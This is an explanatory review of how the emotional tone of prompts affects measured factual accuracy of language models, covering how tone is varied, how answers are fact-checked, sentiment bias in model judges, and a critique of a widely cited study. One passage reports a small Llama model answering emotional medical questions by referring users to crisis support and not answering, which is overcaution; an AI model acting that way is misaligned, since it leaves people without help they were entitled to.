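# How the emotional tone of a prompt changes the factual accuracy of language model answers

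## What emotional tone is and how researchers vary it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The model's input, called the prompt, includes the user's question and any accompanying text, such as instructions, earlier messages or remarks about the user's day. People who want the same fact write very different prompts. Someone who needs to know the boiling point of water at the top of Mount Everest can ask flatly, politely, in a panic, or while complaining about a physics teacher, but the correct answer is about 70 °C each time.

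Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the new wording carries no emotion. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) turned 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and robotics into 54,756 questions by changing how each question framed its case. The nine models tested could score well on average and still almost never get every wording of a case right. A study of emotional tone therefore has to show that any change in the answers came from the emotion and not just from the rewording.

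### Four things that go by the name of tone

Studies of "tone" or "sentiment" vary at least four different things, which are easy to see on the Everest question.

| What varies | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral prompt) | At what temperature does water boil at the top of Mount Everest? |
| The user's feeling | I'm so worried about this trip. At what temperature does water boil at the top of Mount Everest? |
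| Politeness or insult | Listen, you useless machine: at what temperature does water boil at the top of Mount Everest? |
| Claims about stakes | I'll lose my job if this is wrong. At what temperature does water boil at the top of Mount Everest? |
| A loaded question | Why does water boil at a higher temperature at the top of Mount Everest? |

Researchers classify the user's feeling either by valence (positive or negative) or as a named emotion. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) uses sadness, anger, happiness and desperation, the last to add urgency.

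Politeness concerns how the user treats the model. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) began their questions with phrases ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" A frightened person can be polite, so politeness and feeling are separate in principle, but they overlap in practice. Zhao and colleagues generated emotional sentences using instructions that define the emotion as the person's feeling towards the assistant and permit mild insults, so some of their angry prompts are probably also rude.

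Claims about stakes promise a reward or threaten a penalty, and a user can type one in any mood. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested several in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. The trade publication Search Engine Journal lists the wordings, including "If you get this wrong, I will report you to HR!"

A loaded question presupposes, or takes for granted, a disputed or false claim. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of a man who believes that France has a king and asks how old the king is. Any number would be wrong, so the correct answer rejects the presupposition. The loaded Everest question presupposes that water boils at a higher temperature there, but it boils at a lower one because the air pressure is lower. A model that explains why the temperature is higher gives a false answer even though the prompt contains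 no emotion. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most questions people really ask models presuppose only true things, which is a reason to count loaded questions separately.

Some tone studies change more than the tone of a prompt. *Prompt Sentiment* (Gandhi and Gandhi, 2025), the source of the best-known figures on this subject, contrasts the neutral "Discuss economic policies in 2024" with the negative "Why are 2024 policies failing?" The second prompt expresses hardly any feeling but makes a different request, and a reply that lists only failures does what the user asked. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) uses 52 questions, each written in three tones. The negative version of the neutral "Does coffee improve concentration?" is "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration", followed by a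 request for agreement. This version gives an opinion about the correct answer, so a model that changes its reply may be going along with that opinion, whether or not it also responds to the tone.

### Three ways to make an emotional version

The most thorough method is to rewrite the whole prompt, as in "Ugh, at what stupid temperature does water even boil on top of miserable Mount Everest?" This spreads the emotion through the sentence, as in speech, but it can also change the content. "Why won't water get properly hot on that miserable mountain?" sounds just as annoyed, but its answer is no longer a number. A rewrite can also make the prompt longer and its grammar more complex.

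Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, trained a model to rewrite mathematics and science problems in six emotions. They then compared the numbers and quantity words automatically, had a second model judge whether the problem was still the same, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand. They replaced the 0.8 to 1.4% of rewrites whose content had changed. They also produced paraphrases of matching length with no emotion in them. Those caused no systematic change in accuracy, whereas the emotional rewrites lowered it, so length and rewording alone do not explain the result. However, rewrites with disgusting content but no emotional words also lowered accuracy, by about 3.5 percentage points, so some of the apparent effect of the user's emotion could come from unpleasant subject matter.

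Researchers have less control over a rewrite when they give the model looser instructions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) used a model to rewrite patients' messages, with instructions to add "colorful" language or to make the patient sound more unsure. How sure a patient is about a symptom is medical information, so making the patient sound more unsure may change what a doctor should conclude.

Researchers can vary the tone by adding an emotional sentence and leaving the question itself unchanged, as in "I'm seriously freaking out about this! At what temperature does water boil at the top of Mount Everest?" Zhao and colleagues required the addition to be exactly one sentence of five to eight words that didn't change the question's numbers, scope or difficulty. Shi and colleagues added a sentence expressing one of four emotions either before or after each question, making 13,312 emotional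 versions of 1,664 originals. *Green Shielding* (2026) separately tests two changes that often occur together. One test adds a sentence of urgency and anxiety to the end of a medical exam question, and another only changes the exam's third-person description to the first person.

Adding emotion to a prompt also makes it longer, with text that has no bearing on the correct answer. The emotion may imply an instruction too, since a person in a panic usually wants reassurance or a quick reply. Shi and colleagues found that one small Llama model sometimes responded to emotional medical questions by referring the user to crisis support instead of answering.

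A Polish-language pilot study shows how hard it is to keep instructions out of emotional prompts. In *Contextual Effects of Emotionally Valenced Feedback Prompts on LLM Response Style*, Skierkowska, Kurowski and colleagues (2026) put 42 everyday requests to three models, followed up with praise or criticism, and compared the replies before and after. The praise included "Great answer! Keep it up!" and the criticism included "Check the facts before answering!" That criticism is an instruction, so a model that changes its reply afterwards may be following the instruction rather than responding to the tone. The researchers acknowledge that their negative prompts mix emotion with correction, and they regard the positive ones as the cleaner test. Even the praise tells the model that its last answer was good and that more like it would be welcome. The study measured length, vocabulary and readers'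 preferences, not whether the answers were correct, so it is useful here as a warning about method.

The third method places the question in an emotional story: "My daughter's expedition leaves tomorrow. I haven't slept, and the guide laughed when I asked whether they can make their water safe up there. At what temperature does water boil at the top of Mount Everest?" Real messages often look like this. Shi and colleagues give the example of a student who feels stupid after struggling for hours with a mathematics problem that everyone said was easy. A story adds more length than the other methods, and it also introduces people, facts and a purpose, any of which can change what a good answer is. Here the parent is worried about safe drinking water, so a sensible reply might spend more words on that than on the boiling point.

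*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) offers some evidence on how much is lost when models add emotion to a text, though it studied arguments instead of questions. Eight models added emotion to arguments through storytelling, imagery, vivid language or loaded words, and human annotators checked whether the reasoning was still intact. Three of the eight models damaged the reasoning at least some of the time when they used storytelling. The stories also tended to be less coherent than the versions with loaded words.

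How researchers add emotion to a prompt can affect accuracy more than which emotion they choose. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues measured 95.0% accuracy for the model Llama 3.3 with the original wording and 95.1% with a sentence expressing surprise in front. When they paraphrased the problem in the surprised condition, accuracy fell to 87.2%. They attribute the drop to the paraphrasing, but the cause is still unclear because their comparison did not include emotion-free paraphrases, and those used by Dokme and colleagues caused no such drop.

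### Confirming the tone

Researchers need to check that an emotional prompt conveys the emotion they intended. The simplest check is a word-list tool such as VADER or TextBlob, which scores a text by combining ratings of how positive or negative its words are. VADER does well on the kind of text it was built for. Its developers reported a correlation of 0.881 between its scores and averaged human ratings of tweets, according to *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026). The same paper found VADER unreliable on sarcasm, negation, quoted claims and bad news in neutral language. VADER may well score an angry user's "Oh great, more physics" as positive. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) reports that VADER also reacts to technical words such as "error" and "block" in passages that express no feeling.

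Trained sentiment classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. They process the whole sentence and give a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) found that they matched human labels on news articles much better than word lists did. The word lists put most of the articles in the neutral class. Sarcasm remains a problem for classifiers. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), the error rate was 7.9% on ordinary reviews and 18.9% on sarcastic ones.

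Some classifiers have no neutral class. Those trained on SST-2, a standard collection of labelled sentences from film reviews, give only a positive and a negative score (*Enhanced Sentiment Interpretation via a Lexicon-Fuzzy-Transformer Framework*, 2025). Gandhi and Gandhi used classifiers of this kind, which cannot confirm that a prompt is neutral, so only VADER, TextBlob and the human annotators could check the neutral prompts. The annotators agreed with one another 92% of the time.

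Human raters are probably the best check on whether a rewrite conveys the intended emotion, though also the slowest. Dokme and colleagues showed each of their rewrites to three people, and the majority picked the intended emotion in 86.9% of cases. Anger did worst, at 55%, mostly because raters took it for disgust. A classifier scored 99.3% on the same texts, but it had also guided the training of the rewriting model, which explains some of the agreement. Confusing anger with disgust matters for claims about one particular emotion but hardly matters for claims about valence.

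Checks of this sort don't catch loaded questions. "Why are 2024 policies failing?" is negative by any measure of sentiment, but its meaning also differs from that of the neutral question it is paired with.

### Baselines, pairs and percentages

Every study in this field measures the effect of tone against a neutral prompt, which asks the same question without emotional wording. Dobariya and Kumar used the question with no prefix, while Gandhi and Gandhi wrote a neutral variant of each prompt alongside the positive and negative ones. A bare question is an imperfect baseline because it is shorter than the emotional version. A stricter test would add a neutral sentence as long as the emotional wording, such as "It is Tuesday and the kettle is on."

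The standard design is the paired comparison, in which the model gets the same question in each tone. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used original exam questions as the neutral version and added a very polite or very rude opening. They ran every version ten times, because a model's replies can vary by chance from one run to the next. For each question they took the share of correct replies in one tone (a) and subtracted the share in the other (b), then averaged over all N questions:

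Δ = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Subtracting one tone's score from the other's cancels out each question's difficulty, because a hard question is hard in both tones. Cai and colleagues put a 95% confidence interval around Δ. The interval is narrower when there are more questions and when the differences vary less from question to question. If it includes zero, the data do not establish a difference between the tones.

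Emotional tone can change individual answers without changing average accuracy much. In *Green Shielding*, the anxious sentence changed the answer in 13.6% of cases on one set of medical questions, but accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.7% because gains on some questions largely offset losses on others.

Studies also report differences in accuracy either in percentage points or as relative changes. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with neutral prompts and 76 right with angry ones, its accuracy drops by 4 percentage points, and the relative drop is 4 divided by 80, or 5%. For a weaker model that falls from 20 right to 16, the drop is again 4 percentage points, but the relative drop is 20%. The 8.4% and 2.8% drops that Gandhi and Gandhi report are relative, while Dokme and colleagues give theirs in percentage points.

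The results disagree even when converted to one scale. Dokme and colleagues found drops of 2 to 10 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues added sentences to prompts and found mostly small shifts in both directions, while *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports changes that are all below 2%. Dobariya and Kumar got better answers with rude prompts, and *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (2023) reports that some emotional additions help and others hurt. Meincke and colleagues saw no meaningful overall effect from tips or threats. Some of this disagreement must come from differences in what researchers called tone, and some from the models and questions they chose. How each study decided that an answer was true also matters.

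## How answers are checked for truth

Factual accuracy is the share of answers, or of claims within answers, that are true according to a stated method of checking. These methods range from comparing a number with a list to asking another language model to judge the answer, so two researchers can report different accuracy for identical replies. All of the methods produce errors, and in a study of tone, the errors that matter most are those that affect emotional answers more than neutral ones.

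### Marking against an answer key

A short program usually marks the replies against an answer key, which is a list of correct answers. It picks out the final answer from each reply, such as a letter for a multiple-choice question or a number for a mathematics problem, and compares it with the key. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of questions. On the question about the boiling point of water at the top of Everest, a reply of about 70 °C scores one and 90 °C scores zero.

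Answer keys suit studies that only add an emotional sentence to a question, such as the one by Shi and colleagues, because the same key works for both versions. The tone of the reply doesn't affect the score, since the grading program compares only the final answer with the key.

The weak point of checking against an answer key is picking the answer out of the reply. Suppose the question is at what temperature water boils on a high mountain, and the key says 70 °C. A program that looks for the number 70 marks "about 158 °F" wrong, although it is correct. A reply that comforts the user and never gives a temperature also scores zero, although it contains nothing false, so lower accuracy can mean more false answers or just more missing ones. The program also gives full marks to "70 °C, so pasta cooks faster up there", even though pasta cooks more slowly in cooler water. Many questions people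 ask chatbots, such as what to make of a new tax, have no short correct answer to put in a key.

### Checking a claim against Wikipedia

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a dataset of 185,445 short, labeled claims, and also the task of assigning those labels automatically. Researchers use it to train and test fact-checking programs, which are sometimes called FEVER too. Gandhi and Gandhi, for example, list FEVER as one of their fact-checking models without saying which program they ran.

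To build the *FEVER* dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators turned sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages into claims, then altered the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "NotEnoughInfo". For claims they labelled supported or refuted, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

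*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes the three steps that a checker for this task usually follows. The checker finds Wikipedia pages that may bear on the claim, selects the most relevant sentences, and compares the claim with them to choose a label. For the claim "Water boils at a higher temperature on Mount Everest than at sea level", it might retrieve the page on boiling points, select a sentence saying that the boiling point falls as pressure falls, and output "refuted".

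Any of these steps can go wrong. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, when guessing would get about 33%. When they also required the right evidence, the figure fell to 31.87%. Part of that gap may come from the dataset, because the annotators missed some sentences that would have counted as evidence. They found 72.36% of the evidence that experts found with no time limit. In a later competition, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the organisers had people assess the new evidence that competing systems found and added it to the test set.

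The label "NotEnoughInfo" covers some claims that most readers would call false. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to use it for "Shakira is Canadian" even if Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. A score that counts these claims as harmless will therefore miss some probable errors.

Chatbot answers differ a good deal from FEVER claims, which are about nine words long and contain a single fact. *CFEVER* (2024) cites a count in which 87% of FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia page. FEVER also uses a copy of Wikipedia from June 2017. A checker that relied on that copy could not check claims about economic policies in 2024, and it might reject the correct height of Mount Everest, which Nepal and China revised from 8,848 to 8,849 metres in 2020.

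### Looking up published fact-checks

Google's Fact Check Tools search published articles by journalists and other fact-checkers. A program sends in a claim, and the service returns similar claims, along with who made each one, which organisation checked it and the verdict in that organisation's words. The researcher must then decide whether a returned claim is close enough to the original and how to score verdicts such as "misleading" or "half true".

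Matching a claim to a published fact-check is quick and relies on human checking, but most claims have no match. Fact-checkers write about claims that are disputed, popular or harmful, and few have a reason to publish a verdict on, for example, the air pressure at 8,849 metres. Even answers about well-known rumours consist mostly of claims that nobody has checked. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 170 answers from eleven models to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. The answers contained 1,913 usable claims. None had an existing verdict, so annotators had to check each one, at about $7.50 per claim.

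A study that uses Google's tools therefore has to report how it handled claims that had no match. If it dropped them, its score covers only a small and unusual part of each answer. That part may also differ with the tone of the prompt, because fact-checkers are more likely to have checked an alarming claim than a dull one.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A long answer is rarely all true or all false. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a way of scoring one by splitting it into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checking every statement against a chosen source. The result is the answer's factual precision:

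precision = (1/|A|) × Σ [C supports a]

Here A is the set of statements in the answer, |A| is the number of statements, and C is the source. The bracket is 1 if the source supports statement a and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't lower the score.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, every statement matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Equal weight is hard to defend when the user asked for one fact. If the user asks at what temperature water boils on a mountain, an answer that gives the wrong temperature and nine correct details about the mountain scores 90%. In Niwa and colleagues' data, only about a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and all six models they tested as checkers did worse on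 those claims than on the supplementary ones.

Two methods from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, use web searches instead of a fixed source. In SAFE, a language model splits the answer into statements and rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself. For example, "They boil it twice" can't be checked until "they" and "it" are replaced with names. The model then discards statements that are irrelevant to the question and searches Google for evidence on the rest. VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify, which is meant to leave out opinions and advice.

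An invented example shows how much the score depends on the method. Suppose a model answers the Everest question at length and makes the ten claims below. A FEVER-style checker labels one claim at a time, so someone has to split the answer for it too. The second column shows the labels this checker might assign from current Wikipedia introductions, and the third shows what a claim-by-claim method might find on the web.

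| Claim | Wikipedia introductions | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Water boils at about 70 °C at the top of Mount Everest. | Undecided | Supported |
| 2. It boils at a lower temperature there because the air pressure is lower. | Supported | Supported |
| 3. The air pressure at the top is about a third of that at sea level. | Undecided | Supported |
| 4. Everest is about 8,849 metres high. | Supported | Supported |
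| 5. The border between Nepal and China crosses the summit. | Supported | Supported |
| 6. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953. | Supported | Supported |
| 7. Pasta cooks faster at the top than at sea level. | Refuted | Refuted |
| 8. Guides on the mountain hear this question every day. | Undecided | Undecided |
| 9. Most climbers drink less tea than they should. | Undecided | Undecided |
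| 10. Tea made at the top tastes dreadful. | Undecided | Undecided |

The answer contains one clear error. Its score still runs from 40% to 90%, depending on the source and on what the researcher does with undecided claims:

| Undecided claims | Wikipedia introductions | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Leave out | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Count as true | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

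An answer's measured accuracy depends on how claims that are neither supported nor refuted are counted. Of the claims that Niwa and colleagues checked, 48.6% were supported, 13.1% were refuted, 29.2% were undecidable, and 9.1% were opinions or remarks that could not be true or false. Those answers are 49% accurate if only supported claims count as true, as in the formula for factual precision. They are 79% accurate if only supported and refuted claims are included, and 87% accurate if only refuted claims count as false.

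The treatment of undecided claims matters for tone because an emotional prompt may well encourage chatty remarks like claims 8 to 10. If the model adds two more of them, the score with web search falls from 60% to 50% under the first treatment, stays at 86% under the second and rises from 90% to 92% under the third, even though the answer is no more or less true. If a study reports lower accuracy for emotional prompts without saying how it treated undecided claims, the drop could come from extra remarks of this kind rather than from more false claims.

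Precision also takes no account of what an answer leaves out. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts or by refusing to answer more often. A measure called F1 at K, introduced along with SAFE, adds a reward for quantity. The researcher chooses K, the number of supported facts that a full answer should contain. For an answer with S supported and N unsupported claims:

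P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

P is precision, the share of claims that are supported, and R is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. The ten-claim answer has six supported claims under web search, and if the other four count as unsupported, P is 0.6. With K set to 10, R is also 0.6, and so is F1 at K. A curt answer that makes only claims 1 to 3 has a P of 1 but an R of 0.3, so it scores 0.46, less than the long answer. Setting K to 3 reverses the ranking, with the curt answer scoring 1 and the long one 0.75.

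Gandhi and Gandhi found that replies to negative prompts were 17.6% shorter than replies to neutral ones, while essays and blog-style replies to positive prompts were 8.1% longer. A truth score that depends on length therefore reflects these differences as well as any change in accuracy.

### Human raters and language models as judges

Researchers can also ask people to rate how true an answer is. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed 106 people two GPT-4 replies to each of 30 questions, one from a plain prompt and one from a prompt with an added sentence such as "This is very important to my career". The raters scored each reply for overall quality, responsibility and truthfulness. The truthfulness scale ran from 1 (incorrect and misleading) to 5 (fully consistent with the facts). The researchers report high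 variance in the results, which they attribute to the subjectivity of the measures.

People seem to agree more when the task is narrower. Niwa and colleagues had three professional annotators judge single claims using the same set of web pages. When two more people relabelled 50 of those claims from the recorded evidence, all the labels matched for 94% of the 50. The two studies are not directly comparable, but judging whether a page supports one sentence is easier than rating the truthfulness of a whole reply from 1 to 5.

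Language models now do much of this rating because they are cheaper. The model receives instructions, the question and either one answer to score or two to choose between. It may get no evidence, and then its rating depends on what it learned in training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that such judges favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers, and possibly answers they had written themselves.

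A judge model's truth scores can also be accurate but misleading, because a model can score well by never committing itself to anything. Li and colleagues tested their emotional sentences on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. One trained model marked each reply as true or false and another marked it as informative or uninformative, and both agree with people more than 90% of the time. With the sentence "Are you sure that's your final answer? It might be worth taking another look", the share of true replies from one small model, Vicuna-13b, rose from 77% to 100%, but the share of informative replies fell from 32% to zero.

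### How often automatic checkers are right

The best automatic checkers of late 2026 judge about four in five claims correctly, even when they are given the document to check them against. This figure comes from LLM-AggreFact, a test of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, each with a source document and a human label. Scores are in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing gets 50%.

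Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their company's system, which combines three models, averaged 79.5%, almost exactly the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard. The system's results ranged from 60% to 91% across the eleven datasets, so the average is a poor guide to how well a checker will do on a particular kind of answer.

Checking a chatbot's answer is harder because the checker must first find the evidence. Niwa and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when models had to locate the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) concludes that fact-checking depends on how the evidence is arranged in the model's input as well as on having it.

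Balanced accuracy also hides which kind of mistake a checker makes. Two of the models that Hobbs and Hinson combined, when used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. Mistakes like these distort a comparison between tones even if they are equally common in every tone. Let p be the true share of correct claims, s the share of correct claims that the checker accepts and u the share of false claims that it catches. The accuracy that the study reports is then:

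measured accuracy = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − u)

If a checker accepts 89% of correct answers and rejects 67% of wrong ones, a set of answers that is 90% correct scores 83.4%, and a set that is 80% correct scores 77.8%. The real difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 5.6. An imperfect checker with the same error rates for every tone therefore makes the effect of tone look smaller than it is.

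### Whether tone sways the checker

Measured accuracy can fall even when the answers are equally accurate, if emotional wording makes a checker reject more correct claims. Suppose that answers in both tones are 90% correct, but that the checker accepts only 84% of the correct claims in emotional answers instead of 89%. Measured accuracy then falls from 83.4% to 78.9%. This 4.5-point drop is more than half the size of the one that Gandhi and Gandhi report for negative prompts.

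Changing an article's tone can make fake-news detectors less accurate. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) told a language model to rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. They first made real articles negative and fake ones positive. On articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, a detector built on the model RoBERTa fell from 81.3 to 59.8 in macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives real and fake articles equal weight. A detector trained to ignore publishers' writing styles lost 11.5 points, and two general language models lost about 5 each.

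The researchers then compared the mistakes each tone caused in Llama 3.1 8B. In a collection of celebrity news, the model had correctly recognised 633 real articles in their original wording. It called 299 of them fake after a negative rewrite and 260 after a positive one, but only 81 after a neutral one. Fake articles passed as real most often when their tone was neutral. The model seems to have treated both positive and negative emotion as a sign of falsehood, a bias that would count against answers to happy prompts as well as angry ones.

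Some of these rewrites changed the facts. When an expert compared 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewrites, all the neutral versions were faithful, but only 70% of the negative ones were, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. This could explain part of the result for the negative versions. The detectors also judged each article from its text alone, so they had little information beyond how it was written. A checker that compares a claim with evidence has less need to rely on tone.

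Language-model judges react more strongly to emotional tone, though in a different task. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines sentiment bias as a tendency to favour answers with certain emotional tones. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked six models to choose the better of two answers to mathematics and science questions, then rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and asked again. The judges kept their original choice in only 65 to 80% of cases, compared with at least 97% when they saw the same unaltered pair twice. They tended to reject whichever answer had been made emotional. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest.

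Newer judges are no better at this. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated the test on 150 questions with five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. With both answers in their original wording, the median judge picked the better one 97% of the time. When the better answer had an emotional tone, that fell to 30%, worse than chance. Emotion in the worse answer made almost no difference, since the judges were already rejecting it. The median judge kept its verdict in 56% of cases after a cheerful rewrite of the better answer, 25% after a sad one, 24% after a fearful one and 20% after an angry one.

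Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent, so these figures don't mean that the judges mistook true answers for false ones. The judges had to weigh helpfulness and several other qualities along with accuracy. One of the angry rewrites opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a judge can reasonably mark that down as unhelpful. Lukassen and colleagues add that an emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear. They found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which would fit that explanation.

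Still, the result is a reason for caution in fact-checking, because some of the same models do both jobs. Jev and Clef belong to a new class of models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In November 2026, both were among the five highest-scoring single models on LLM-AggreFact, with 78.7% and 79.0%. In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, emotion in the better answer reduced Jev's accuracy from 100% to 27% and Clef's from 100% to 42%. Neither result measures how these models would label a single emotional claim when they can compare it with a document.

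The risk that a reply's tone will affect its accuracy score depends on the scoring method. An answer key removes the risk, provided that the program can find the final answer. Claim-by-claim scoring should reduce it, because "Terrifyingly, water boils at a mere 70 °C up there!" becomes "Water boils at about 70 °C at the top of Mount Everest" before anyone checks it. A judge that rates the whole reply is given the emotional wording along with the facts. Tahmasebi and colleagues found a remedy that would also apply to such judges: they rewrote every article in a neutral tone before classifying it and trained their detector on neutral versions too. Researchers who compare tones could rewrite the replies they collect in the same way and score both versions. As long as the rewriting didn't change the facts, any difference between the two scores would show how much tone affected the checker.

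## Measured drops in open-ended answers

Most chatbot requests call for a few sentences or paragraphs of prose, and the best-known figures on emotional tone come from a test of such answers. In March 2025, Gandhi and Gandhi of the company Joyspace AI reported that language models were less accurate with positive prompts and even less accurate with negative ones. Other studies of open-ended answers found drops of different sizes, and one found a rise.

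### The study behind the 8.4% figure

Gandhi and Gandhi collected 500 prompts covering six uses of language models: content such as essays and news articles, conversation, legal and financial analysis, health, creative writing, and technical documentation. They made positive, neutral and negative versions of each prompt and tested five models. They rated the replies on coherence, factual accuracy and bias, and on whether a reply was more emotional than its prompt.

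Accuracy was highest with neutral prompts. The last column of the table is simply 100% minus the accuracy score.

| Tone of prompt | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop | Not counted as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92.3% | – | – | 7.7% |
| Positive | 89.7% | 2.6 | 2.8% | 10.3% |
| Negative | 84.5% | 7.8 | 8.4% | 15.5% |

The published figures are relative drops in accuracy of 2.8% for positive wording and 8.4% for negative wording. The same result looks more serious when expressed as errors, because positive wording raised the share of answers that didn't count as accurate by a third and negative wording doubled it.

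The models were ChatGPT version 4, Claude 1.3, DeepSeek 2.0, Gemini 1 and LLaMA 2. Gandhi and Gandhi call these the latest versions, but some were already out of date when the paper appeared. Claude 1.3, for example, dates from 2023, and Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 by then. All five are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models.

### How much of the drop could be chance

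Gandhi and Gandhi give no error bars, which would show how much the scores might vary by chance. They also don't report accuracy for each model, so the drop could be similar in all five or come mostly from one or two.

A rough calculation is still possible. Suppose that each tone received 500 scores and that each score was simply right or wrong. The standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that luck alone would produce between two tones, is then:

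SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates and n is 500. The drop from neutral to negative prompts is 7.8 percentage points, about 3.9 times its standard error of 2.0 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 10,000 tries. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 11.7 points. The drop from neutral to positive prompts is 2.6 points, about 1.4 times its standard error of 1.8 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 6.1 points.

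The actual number of scores per tone could be higher or lower than the assumed 500. If all five models answered every prompt, there were 2,500 scores per tone, and the positive drop would be 3.2 standard errors. That figure would overstate the evidence, because the models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. If only half of the prompts could be scored for truth, the negative drop would be 2.7 standard errors and the positive drop 1.0. The negative drop is hard to attribute to chance in any of these cases, but the positive drop could well be due to chance.

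*Sticks and Stones*, a larger study with paired questions by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, gives much tighter estimates. It covered 28,000 trials on five models from 2026, using reasoning questions instead of open-ended prompts. Positive and negative wording each lowered scores by only 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points compared with neutral wording, and their effects were equal to within about half a point. In Gandhi and Gandhi's figures, by contrast, negative prompts scored 5.2 points below positive ones.

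### What the scores measured

The drop for negative prompts may not be a drop in truthfulness, even if it isn't due to chance. Gandhi and Gandhi name two automatic checks in their methods section, FEVER and Google's search of published fact-checks. In their results, they attribute the scores to FEVER and human annotators and don't mention Google. They don't explain how the annotators judged truth or how they combined those judgements with the automatic scores. They report annotator agreement only for the tone of the prompts. They also suggest more human evaluation as future work, so it's unclear how much went into these scores.

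They don't say how they scored undecided claims, although this can change the score a lot. A FEVER-style checker leaves many claims undecided, so a neutral score as high as 92.3% probably means they left these claims out or counted them as true.

The creative prompts are another problem, because it isn't clear what factual accuracy means for a poem or a screenplay. If a story says "The mayor had poisoned the well", a fact-checker may find nothing about the mayor, or may find a real mayor who didn't poison a well. Fiction is unlikely to explain the whole result. If creative writing made up a sixth of the prompts and the other five areas showed no drop, its score would have to fall by 47 points to lower the average by 7.8. But a 15-point fall in creative writing would account for about a third of the drop under negative prompts.

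The rewording itself may matter more. "Why are 2024 policies failing?" and its positive counterpart, "How have 2024 policies succeeded?", each assume that one side of a political dispute is right. Gandhi and Gandhi report that the replies took the same side as the prompt, which they count as bias. A one-sided reply can be entirely true, but it is also likely to include disputed claims, such as that a particular tax caused a particular closure. A neutral reply can be limited to facts that are easier to support, such as what the tax was and when it started. The negative prompts may therefore have led to claims that were harder to support, even if the models had just as much information about the subject.

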